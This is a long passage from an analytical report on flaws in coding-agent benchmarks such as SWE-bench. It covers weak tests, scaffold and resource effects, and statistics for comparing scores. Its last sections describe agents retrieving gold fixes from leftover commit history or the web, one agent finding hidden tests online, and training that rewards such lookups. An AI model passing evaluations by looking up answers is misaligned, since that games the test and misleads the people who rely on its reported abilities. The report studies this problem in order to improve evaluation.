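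Both audits looked only at tasks already picked out as suspicious, so neither rate applies to the rest. In particular, the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to Verified as a whole. If the engineers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty, but the audit gives no figure for the other 362 tasks. Those probably contain few overly strict tests, because o3 passed them reliably and could hardly have done so without meeting every requirement. They may contain many low-coverage tests, though, since a lax test makes a task easier to pass and so keeps it out of a sample of failures.

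The same caution applies to the 445 Pro tasks that the filter didn't flag. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* eventually repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, far more than OpenAI judged to be broken. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a team rewriting a benchmark will also fix flaws that seldom change a result. But the higher figure suggests that OpenAI's filter missed many imperfect tasks.

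How often these faults occur seems to depend on how the tasks are written. Ding checked four more benchmarks for names, paths and values missing from the task descriptions. A third or more of the tasks had this fault in benchmarks that used release notes or summaries written by a language model as descriptions. Almost none had it in benchmarks whose makers had screened the tasks or written the descriptions to match the tests.

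### Wrong patches that pass

OpenAI's audits mostly concern correct work that fails. Four studies looked for incorrect work that passes, each with a different method.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 patches from an agent built on GPT-4 that had passed the original benchmark's tests. Three of the researchers compared each patch by hand with the human fix. They judged 78 (31.08%) to be wrong, incomplete or in the wrong part of the code. For another 82, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Removing both groups lowered the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%.

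Less than half of that fall comes from weak tests. The 78 doubtful patches account for 3.4 of the 8.5 points, and the given-away solutions for 3.6. The other 1.5 points come from 35 tasks that the official results listed as solved, although their logs did not show that every test had passed.

Some of the manual judgements are also questionable. One patch lets a program iterate over Django's ordered set in reverse. The researchers marked it as incorrect because it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the human patch reverses the dictionary itself. But reversing a Python dictionary yields its keys in reverse order, so the two patches as described should behave identically.

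UTBoost automates the search for inadequate tests. A language model writes extra tests for a task, and the researchers look for AI patches that give different results from the gold patch on those tests. Two researchers then decide by hand whether the original tests were inadequate. They found 26 such tasks in Verified, and the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks. The researchers probably missed some inadequate tests, because the method works only on tasks that at least one agent has solved and they used a 2024 model, GPT-4o, to write the new tests.

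The same study found faults in the marking software, which reads the name and result of each test from a text log. It misread some names, for example when an entry ran over two lines. The researchers corrected the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks, which exposed 79 patches that the software had wrongly passed. Together, the new tests and the corrected software caught 169 wrong patches. An audit therefore has to check the marking software as well as the tests.

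SWE-ABS, from Yu and another group of colleagues, uses the deliberately wrong patches described earlier and also traces which lines of code a fix affects, adding tests for those that the original tests never run. With the strengthened tests, the 30 agents in the study lost an average of 14.56 points, or 11.22 if one leaves out the 53 tasks whose new tests the researchers had to correct by hand. The researchers also strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, where the average loss was 16.46 points, so a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests.

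UTBoost and SWE-ABS add tests to a task once and then apply them to every patch. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests written in advance can't anticipate every way an agent will go wrong, so it examines each successful patch separately. An AI agent breaks the task description into requirements and writes a test for any requirement that the patch seems to violate. The test counts only if the gold patch passes it. A second agent then checks, without using the gold patch as a guide, that the description requires the tested behaviour.

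The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol twice on every Verified task. The model passed 805 of 1,000 attempts, and TestJack refuted 61 of those passes. On Pro, TestJack refuted 219 of 751 passes, which lowered the score from 51.4% to 36.4%. Across five benchmarks and several models, it refuted 34.4% of passes and lowered the overall score from 50.6% to 33.2%, although about 70% of the attempts came from one benchmark, DeepSWE.

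The table compares the results on Verified. For SWE-Bench+, it shows only the effect of weak tests. Also removing the 37 tasks whose issue or comments contained the solution lowers the score to 10.0%.

| Study | Passing patches rejected | Change in score | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench+ | 25 of 112, from one agent | 22.4% to 17.4% | not studied |
| UTBoost | 169, from 45 agents | 55.0% to 53.6% for the leader | 11 of 45 places change, and the top two tie |
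| SWE-ABS | 2,184 of 11,041, from 30 agents | 78.8% to 62.2% for the leader | all 30 places change, and the leader falls to fifth |
| TestJack | 61 of 805, from one agent | 80.5% to 74.4% | not studied |

SWE-ABS rejected about 20% of passing patches and TestJack under 8%, but they applied different standards to different patches, and TestJack's patches came from a newer model. Yao and colleagues argue that SWE-ABS derives expected behavior from the gold patch and so can penalize choices that the description leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. When they ran SWE-ABS on three other benchmarks, their full audit agreed with only 50.4% of its rejections. It agreed with 49.2% of the rejections from their own cheaper version of the audit, which reuses tests across patches. Both results suggest that a test that is fair to one patch can be unfair to another, and that someone needs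 to check each rejection against the description.

For that reason, TestJack's figure of 6.1 points is probably the best available estimate of how much weak tests raise a recent model's score on Verified. Wang and colleagues used a different method and estimated 6.2 points for older agents. TestJack's method still relies on language models to judge what a description requires, and it can't detect a requirement that the gold patch fails to meet.

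### Why scores exceed the apparent ceiling

If 82 tasks in Verified are impossible to solve fairly, an agent that solves all the others should score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. For a while, the results were consistent with this. OpenAI noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and faulty tasks were one obvious explanation.

Then Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which an online page of notes on SWE-bench lists as an average over five trials. One reader commented on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a forum post about the model, that Verified had clearly seemed to level off well below 100% and that they hadn't been sure a score this high was possible.

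Let $g$ be the share of the 82 faulty tasks that an agent passes. Even if it solves every other task, its score $R$ can be no higher than

$$
R_{\max} = \frac{418 + 82g}{500}.
$$

For a score of 93.9%, $g$ must be at least 0.63. The model failed only about 30 tasks per run, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82, and more if any of its failures were on sound tasks. The 95.5% that Anthropic later reported for Claude Mythos 5 raises the minimum to 59.

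Pro has a milder version of the same puzzle. OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3% on the public tasks, but its two counts of broken tasks seem to imply ceilings of about 73% and 66%. Those counts include tasks with low-coverage tests, which don't stop an agent from passing. Excluding those tasks leaves roughly 170 to 180 broken ones and a ceiling of 75–77%. An agent that scores 80.3% must still have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that reviewers considered unfair.

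One explanation is that many of these tasks are hard but solvable. OpenAI described the faulty Verified tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable, and its sample included tasks that o3 solved in some of the 64 runs. The engineers may also have judged some sound tasks faulty. A second team checked their work, but OpenAI doesn't report that anyone had to produce a correct patch that the tests rejected. In the SWE-Gym audit, that kind of scrutiny cleared almost half of the disputed tasks. This explanation probably accounts for some of the 51, but it seems unlikely to explain cases like sympy-18199, where the description omits two of the three problems that the tests check.

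Better agents may also guess the missing details from a project's conventions. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and OpenAI accepts that some models might think of it. An agent that reworks all of `nthroot_mod` instead of only adding the missing zero might pass the tests for the other two issues without knowing those issues exist. A human engineer who could do this would deserve some credit, though the benchmark doesn't claim to measure this ability. But agents would have to guess right consistently, because an average over five trials leaves little room for luck. In Ding's data, groups of tests that depended on an unstated name or path passed in only 19.4% of runs, far below the 63% needed here. The comparison is loose because the agents and tasks differed and Ding counted only details that a solver couldn't infer.

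The remaining explanation is memory, either of the fix itself or of later versions of the project. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter named exactly `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that a parameter of that name was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django, and the conclusion that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did add the parameter in version 4.1. The model was using information about later versions of Django, since the old code wasn't enough to determine the name with certainty.

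That trace is direct evidence that one model used memory on one task. OpenAI's probes of what models remember (covered in a later section) make it plausible that this happens elsewhere, but they don't show how many of Mythos Preview's 51 or more passes depended on memory. Memory is the most convincing explanation when the tests require an arbitrary name or an exact message, but when the missing detail follows a pattern in the code, a good guess would be indistinguishable from memory.

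What the extra points mean for models that score above 84% depends on which of the three explanations is right. If the tasks are solvable, the points reflect skill at fixing bugs. If agents are guessing well, the points reflect a sense of how a project's programmers name and arrange things, which is useful but narrower. If agents are remembering, the points are weak evidence of how they would do on new code. With the labels for the 82 tasks, researchers could add the missing requirement to each description and run the models again. A model whose results barely changed would already have been supplying the missing details, and its reasoning on the original versions might show where it got them.

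## Running the benchmark so that scores can be compared

Two published scores may not be comparable even when the tests are sound, because evaluators choose different scaffolds, machines, and limits on time and spending. These choices can shift a score by more than the gap between competing models.

### The scaffold

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, tracks models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. It runs every model in Terminus-2, a scaffold whose only tool is a command line. To check this setup, CAIS also ran some of OpenAI's models in the company's own Codex scaffold. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with the developers' figures.

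| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

The order of the two strongest models depends on the column. Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2 but trails it by 4.3 in the developers' own figures. The faulty tasks that OpenAI found in Pro are unlikely to explain the reversal, since both models were tested on the same ones in every setup.

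GPT-5.4 may not need better tools than a plain command line. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's official leaderboard, lists the model at 59.1% in mini-swe-agent, which is also a command-line scaffold, and Opus 4.6 at only 51.9%. The difference from CAIS's results may have a minor cause. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that Terminus-2 ran out of time 2.7 times as often as mini-swe-agent on another benchmark, because of the way it waits for commands to finish. CAIS also blocked access to the projects' later history and to GitHub, where an agent could find the solution, and other evaluators may not have done so.

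The gap between scaffolds can be much wider. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Mistral's Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 63.5% of the tasks in the researchers' own minimal scaffold and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a more elaborate one. A smaller model, DeepSWE-preview, resolved 31.4% in the minimal scaffold and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. An evaluator who used only R2E-Gym would conclude that the two models were about equal and miss that Devstral-2 resolved about twice as many tasks in the minimal scaffold.

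A shared scaffold lets evaluators compare models that have the same tools, but those tools may suit one model better than another. To measure what a model can do at its best, which is usually the aim when a score informs a judgement of risk, evaluators should try several scaffolds and report the best result, labelled as the best of several. Epoch AI argues that measuring frontier abilities requires leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but warns that using either these products or a shared scaffold involves trade-offs, especially in reproducibility.

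The prompt is part of the scaffold too. Epoch AI uses its prompt to tell the model not to change the tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function and update the visible tests to match, which would be reasonable in ordinary work. But the hidden tests would still use the old name, so the patch would fail.

### Limits on turns, cost and effort

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) first reported a top score of 23.3%, from GPT-5. A revised version of the paper reports a top score of 43.6%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The addition of that model explains very little of the rise, because Claude Sonnet 4, which appears in both versions, went from 17.6% to 42.7%.

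The obvious possible explanation for the doubled scores is a change in the limit on turns, where a turn is one action by the agent and the response it gets. The paper is confusing on this point because its first version gives a maximum of 200 turns and its revision gives 50, which would mean that scores doubled under a tighter limit. Scale Labs gives a more plausible account on the leaderboard, where it says that the older runs had a limit of 50 turns and a cap on cost, while the newer runs had a limit of 250 turns and no cost cap.

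A separate analysis in the revised paper supports the explanation on the leaderboard. To save computing costs, Deng and colleagues used runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. Under those limits, Sonnet 4 scored 17.6%, the same as in the first version, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 25.9%, compared with 41.8% in the main results. The looser limits are probably the main reason scores rose between versions, although the researchers also changed the prompt.

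Scale Labs still contrasts scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with about 23% on SWE-bench Pro and attributes the drop to Pro's greater difficulty and realism. But GPT-5 later scored 18.5 points higher on the same Pro tasks with different settings, so a good part of the drop came from the settings.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. More effort usually costs more and doesn't always raise the score much. On Pro's 276 private tasks, GPT-5 scored 15.7% at high effort and 14.9% at medium, a difference of about two tasks. A higher setting could also lower the score, because a model that thinks longer at each step gets through fewer steps before it reaches a cap on tokens, money or time.

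### Time limits

A tight time limit can lower a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a score of 82% with the benchmark's standard limits. Anthropic considered some of those limits too restrictive for models that think at length, and some of the tasks ambiguous. The score rose to 92.1% when it ran the model again with the corrected tasks of version 2.1 and a four-hour limit, roughly four times the original.

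Anthropic made both changes at once, so Mythos Preview's 10.1-point gain doesn't measure the effect of time alone. The same changes raised GPT-5.4's score in Codex by only 7 points, from 68.3% to 75.3%. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4 therefore grew from 13.7 points to 16.8. Mythos Preview's first score was only 6.9 points above the 75.1% that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.4 with a specialized scaffold.

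A time limit in minutes also makes the score depend on how fast the provider's servers respond, because the same model completes fewer steps before the deadline when it produces text more slowly. Anthropic used its ordinary commercial service so that the score would reflect the speed customers get. It has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but has not measured the effect formally.

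Scores from hosted models can also change over longer periods. Anthropic left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the extended test because it could no longer reproduce the model's earlier results, including its own from February, which had matched the published score. The date of a run is therefore worth recording.

Even careful replications differ a little. Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, measured GPT-5.5 at 81% in mini-swe-agent. Anthropic used the same scaffold and effort level on its own machines and got 83%. The difference is fewer than two of the 89 tasks.

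### Hardware

An agent installs software, compiles code and runs tests, so it can fail because the machine doesn't have enough computing resources. Anthropic ran the experiment described in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* after finding that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing cluster.

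This happened because the cluster's software shut down a container as soon as it used more than its guaranteed memory. A momentary spike could therefore end an attempt that was going well. The official leaderboard used a system that allowed brief spikes.

Anthropic then ran one Claude model with six levels of resources, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's specifications to no cap. Between the strict setting and three times the specified resources, cluster errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the attempts that had hit these errors would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose faster than the errors fell. With no cap, the model scored 6 points higher than under strict enforcement.

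The extra memory at the upper end made the tasks easier. For example, one task requires the agent to fit a statistical model. Some agents first install a large set of data-science packages, which works on a big machine but exhausts the memory of a small one. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and succeed on both. The size of the machine therefore affects whether the benchmark favours agents that use few resources or agents that make good use of heavy tools.

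SWE-bench is less sensitive to memory. On 227 of its problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, which is still enough to reorder a close leaderboard. Anthropic recommends that evaluators publish both the resources guaranteed to each container and the limit at which the system stops it, and leave enough room between the two to absorb spikes in use without raising scores. It advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points unless the two setups are documented and matched.

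### Excluded tasks and substituted models

Some tasks don't run reliably on an evaluator's machines, for example because a test needs the internet. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of Verified's 500 tasks for such reasons. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but all 500 for its later releases.

If an agent scores 80% on 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be from 76.3%, if it failed the missing 23, to 80.9%, if it passed them all. The effect is usually small when the evaluator drops tasks for technical reasons. Epoch AI, which leaves out 16 tasks, calculated that doing so would change GPT-5 mini's score on an official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. But readers can only check this if the evaluator names the missing tasks.

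A score can also include work done by a model other than the one named in the results. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 this happened in 20.9% of attempts, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. Anthropic says these safeguards are why Fable 5 scores slightly lower on certain benchmarks, so the half-point gap between the two models on Verified may have little to do with their programming ability.

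### Variation between identical runs

Scores will still differ between runs when an evaluator fixes every setting. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times on all of Verified. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. Across the 12 combinations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

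Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest token, two runs of the same task can differ, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware's parallel calculations can change which token is picked. On one Django task, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. The other continued with "Let me check", searched a whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

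Setting the temperature to zero can also lower a model's score. DeepSWE-preview's average in the minimal scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's barely changed. Evaluators should use the temperature that the model's developer recommends and run the benchmark several times.

They also need to say how they combine the runs. If an agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, then over $N$ tasks

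$$
\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad
\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}.
$$

When an agent makes $k$ attempts at each task, its score can be the share of tasks it solves at least once or the share it solves every time. For Devstral-2 in the minimal scaffold, Pass@1 was 63.5%, the share solved at least once in five attempts was 76.2%, and the share solved all five times was 49.1%. A developer who quoted the 76.2% beside a rival's Pass@1 would gain almost 13 points without improving the model. To get that success rate on new bugs, a user would also have to tell which of the five patches is right, without hidden tests to help.

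### Standard errors

Repeated runs deal with only one of two sources of chance. The other is the choice of tasks. A different 500 bugs of the same kind would suit a given agent slightly better or worse, however often it attempted each one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two. For an average over $K$ runs of $N$ tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

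$$
\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{1}{K}\,\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}\right)} .
$$

The first term in the brackets is the variation in difficulty between tasks. The second is the variation between attempts at the same task, and the bar over it means an average over tasks. Only the second term shrinks as $K$ grows. With a single run, the two terms add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's average success rate, so

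$$
\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} .
$$

At a score of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points on the 500 tasks of Verified and 1.5 on the 731 public tasks of Pro. At 82% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, it is 4.1. The true value lies within about two standard errors of the score 95% of the time, so a single score of 80% on Verified is consistent with a true value from about 76.5% to 83.5%. The standard error is smaller for scores near 100%, falling to about 0.9 points at 95.5% on Verified.

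Repeating a benchmark run does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks, as the results for Devstral-2 show. The formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for one run at 63.5%. The ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which is due to run-to-run luck. Subtracting the square of 1.1 from the square of 2.2 and taking the square root leaves about 1.9 points for the choice of tasks. Averaging ten runs therefore lowers the standard error only from 2.2 to 1.9 points, and a thousand runs would hardly lower it further.

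The same reasoning applies to Mythos Preview's 82%, which averages five attempts at each of the 89 tasks. Treating the 445 attempts as separate tasks would give a standard error of 1.8 points. The correct figure is between 1.8 and 4.1, the standard error for one attempt per task, and is probably near the upper end if most tasks are either easy or very hard for the model.

Even these calculations are optimistic for SWE-bench, because they treat its tasks as independent draws from all the bugs of interest. A large share of Verified's tasks come from Django, so an agent that understands Django well will do better on many tasks at once, and its performance on other projects is more uncertain than calculated.

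### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

An evaluator who wants to know which of two agents is better can remove much of the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Both agents find many of the same tasks hard, so an unlucky selection lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. To benefit from this, the evaluator has to compare the agents task by task. If only the first agent solves $b$ of the tasks and only the second solves $c$, the difference in scores is $(b-c)/N$, and its standard error is

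$$
\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} .
$$

Tasks that both agents solve, or that neither does, add no error.

Two agents that score 83% and 80% on Verified solve 415 and 400 of its 500 tasks. Liu and colleagues found that leading agents typically have a 93.5% overlap, which would mean that the better agent solves 374 of the weaker one's 400 tasks. That leaves 41 tasks that only the better agent solves and 26 that only the weaker one does. The standard error of the difference is 1.6 points if the evaluator pairs the results by task, and 2.5 points if the evaluator has only the two percentages and treats them as independent. At the usual 5% significance level, the lead would have to be at least 3.2 points with pairing and 4.8 without, so the 3-point lead falls just short even with pairing.

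Pairing and repetition work best together. Pairing the results of similar agents by task cancels most of the error from the choice of tasks. Most of the remaining error is random variation between runs, which averaging reduces. Wang demonstrates this on Verified with two training runs that started from the same model. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. A paired analysis put one ahead by 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

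The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the size of the improvement. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between identical runs and $\delta$ the true difference, both in points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each agent needs about

$$
n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}
$$

runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, which means 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Their calculation covers only run-to-run luck, so it can establish that one agent is better on these 500 tasks but not that it would also be better on others.

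### A minimum reporting list

Epoch AI's page on Verified is a good model, since it gives the prompt, the tools, the token limits, the missing tasks and a dated list of changes. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It gave its version of the benchmark a new number and ran key models again, so that old and new results wouldn't end up in the same ranking. Anyone who publishes a score should state at least:

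- the exact model version, reasoning effort, temperature and date of the run, and how often another model stepped in
- the scaffold and its version, with the full prompt and list of tools
- the limits on turns, tokens and cost, and the share of attempts that reached them
- the time limit per task, and the share of attempts that ran out of time
- the processors and memory guaranteed to each task, the level at which the system stops a container, and how the evaluator scored attempts that crashed
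- the version of the benchmark, the number of tasks run, and the name of every excluded task with the reason
- whether the agent could reach the internet or the project's later history
- the number of runs, the score of each, and whether the headline figure is Pass@1
- the standard error, with a note of whether it covers the choice of tasks or only variation between runs
- the result of every attempt at every task, so that others can make paired comparisons

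## How solutions reach a model before or during the test

An agent can produce the right patch for a SWE-bench task without working out the fix. The model may have seen the fix in its training data, which is contamination, or the agent may come across it while attempting the task, which is run-time leakage. The two are easy to confuse because both can produce a patch that looks suspiciously like the human one. An evaluator can address run-time leakage by sealing off the container and rerunning the benchmark, but can't remove a memorized fix from a trained model. Run-time leakage also tends to show up in the transcript of the agent's actions, whereas a model can use a memorized fix without writing anything about it.

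### What training data can contain

The published dataset is the most obvious source, since anyone can download the tasks, tests and gold patches. But a developer who removed every copy of it from the training data would still have most of the answers there. Recent copies of Django contain the fixes for the Django tasks. The pull requests show those fixes line by line, people discuss them in the issue threads, and the release notes describe many of the changes in plain English. OpenAI cites the wide use and discussion of the projects' code and release notes as one reason contamination is hard for developers to avoid.

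Developers often train agents on repair tasks built the same way as those in SWE-bench. If some of those tasks come from Django or SymPy, the model practises on the same codebases it will be tested on, even if the developer has left out the benchmark's own tasks.

Transcripts of agents attempting a benchmark can also end up in training data. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* released 5,778 such transcripts from a study of three models in three scaffolds. The agents solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, so most of these transcripts contain a working fix.

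### What a model may retain

A model that has seen a fix may not remember it. The table shows how much a model might retain, with the username bug, django-11099, as the example.

| What the model retains | Example | How it can help |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of the project | Django keeps its login code in one package | The agent finds its way around quickly and follows conventions |
| The files involved | The fix belongs in `validators.py` | The agent can skip the search for the fault |
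| The logic of the fix | `$` lets a trailing line break through and `\Z` doesn't | The agent can skip the diagnosis |
| The exact patch | The two changed lines | The agent only has to write them down |
| Details of the tests | The invalid usernames that the tests try | The agent knows what the tests will check, including any unstated requirement |

Repository familiarity is general knowledge of a project without memory of the particular fix. Memorization is the ability to reproduce something specific to the task, such as the gold patch. Either could lead a model to name the right file, because a model that knows Django well can often guess the file from the issue.

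Models can also remember a fix imperfectly. In django-11451, a user complains that Django queries its database even when a login has no username. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and part of that complaint, and the model wrote a patch from memory. OpenAI describes it as the exact gold patch, but the two added lines, though the same, are in a different place. The human fix first checks whether the username arrived under another name, such as "email", and stops only if it finds nothing. The recalled version stops before checking, so it would reject a valid login when the calling code passes an email address instead of a username. An agent that started from this patch would still have to run the existing tests and notice the mistake.

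A model that has memorized a fix may gain nothing from it. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix to the username bug, including the line numbers, when OpenAI gave it only the task's ID. But the issue text already contains the replacement pattern, so a model that had never seen the task would have had almost the same advantage.

### How knowledge becomes points

An agent that already knows which files to change doesn't have to search for them. In the first SWE-bench experiments, Claude 2's score more than doubled when the researchers supplied the right files. Claude 2 couldn't search for files itself, so a modern agent probably gains less, but it is still less likely to run out of turns or time if it can go straight to the fault.

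Remembering the solution helps a model most when neither the issue nor the code determines what the tests require. In django-14725, for example, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`. The user who filed the issue had asked for a way to stop a set of web forms from creating new database records. Existing options in the same functions have names such as `can_delete` and `can_order`, so a programmer who followed the pattern might well choose `can_add` and fail the tests with working code.

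GPT-5.2 passed because it had learned the parameter's name from later versions of Django. In the reasoning OpenAI published, the model inferred that the repository, a development version of Django 4.1, might predate the parameter, and chose to add it. The reasoning also mentioned hidden tests, so the model had identified the kind of test it was given.

The model could have done this without seeing SWE-bench. OpenAI attributes the memory to Django's release notes, which any model should know if it is to be useful to people who work with Django. The model could therefore still pass this task even if its developer removed every trace of the benchmark from the training data. It recalled the option's name, which the task didn't supply, but it also needed some programming skill to write the code.

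A model can also recall a known fix after writing its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a task in which the model built and tested its own solution, then seemed to remember the human one and ended up with exactly the same helper functions. The memory affected the score only if the model's own solution would have failed, for example because the tests required those particular functions.

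### Solutions in the task description

Sometimes the issue itself contains the solution, so the agent doesn't need to remember it or search for it. The SWE-Bench+ study's count of 82 such cases includes solutions given in the comments under an issue. SWE-bench's standard problem statement leaves those comments out, so the agent probably received the solution in fewer than 82 cases. These tasks are realistic, because users often suggest fixes, but they measure whether an agent can apply a suggestion rather than find the cause of a bug.

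SWE-bench Pro adds written requirements to each issue, and some of them give away too much of the solution. One description, for the encrypted email program Tutanota, specified which block of code to change inside which function. The corrected version in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives only the error the program should report when decryption fails. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* rewrote 18 descriptions that gave away too much and dropped another four tasks with the same fault.

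A description needs enough detail that the agent doesn't have to guess what the tests check, but it shouldn't give away the solution. The engineers' rule was to state every behavior that the tests check but not how the human patch achieves it. This can be hard to judge. The engineers rejected 26 claims that a description leaked the solution, more than for any other type of fault.

### Solutions in the project's history and online

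Resetting a repository to an earlier commit changes the files an agent sees but doesn't delete the later commits. In 2025, SWE-bench users reported that its containers still held commits made after the issue, including the fixes, and that an agent could read them. SWE-bench Pro had the same flaw.

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later commits, but evaluators' old copies of the containers still include them. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the leftover commit history in SWE-bench Pro's public containers raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%.

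An agent that reads the history isn't necessarily trying to cheat. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair bluemonday, a program that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug description suggested that an earlier change had caused the problem, so the agent searched the history for the issue number and found the original fix before editing anything. The paper points out that a human developer would have done the same. In real work, though, the history wouldn't contain the fix, because nobody would have written it yet.

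The web is now a larger source of leaks than the repository's history, at least in one detailed audit. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 attempting SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file online and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history.

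Small clues can prompt an agent to look for an existing solution. In one task, the agent tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a data-processing program, but the container's copy of jq was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and searched for the solution. Another agent found a website that showed a task's hidden tests and gold patch.

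### How much looking up the answer raises a score

Jain reports that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of Opus 4.8's successful attempts on Pro, which is roughly 400 tasks. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That is a drop of only about 100 tasks, so the model could apparently have solved about three quarters of the 400 by itself.

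In an experiment in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a model copied the human solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, about two thirds. Some of the other 114 might have failed on a second attempt even with GitHub available, but chance probably explains only a small part of the loss. After a separate project repaired SWE-Bench Pro's tasks and blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 failures became passes.

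Leakage can distort comparisons between models even more than it distorts individual scores, because some models look up answers far more often than others. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor found that Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with ordinary access but by 6.0 points under the restrictions, with both models at maximum effort. The restrictions lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 0.3 points and GPT-5.5's by between 1 and 3.4 points, depending on the effort setting.

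These losses may slightly overstate the effect of leakage, since an agent without internet access can't read ordinary documentation either. They also depend on the prompt. Jain notes that agents tried to look up answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the question, because it promotes its own benchmark, built from private code. But the largest drop Jain reports on Pro, 20.7 points, was for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, so the company probably didn't design the test to make itself look good.

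Newer models may look up answers more because training rewarded them for it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior led to success. If the training containers hold the fixes, finding them is an easy way to succeed. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes this risk in SWE-bench's own containers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-32B in uncleaned containers, they observed it searching the repository history for later commits.

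*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes other ways training environments can leak solutions. In one collection of tasks, the container recorded the deliberately inserted bug as a recent, unsaved change, so an agent could undo it. In another, the environment returned the name and result of each hidden test after every failed submission. If a developer then trains a new model on transcripts of agents that copied a fix this way, the solutions leaked at run time contaminate that model.

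### Closing the routes at run time

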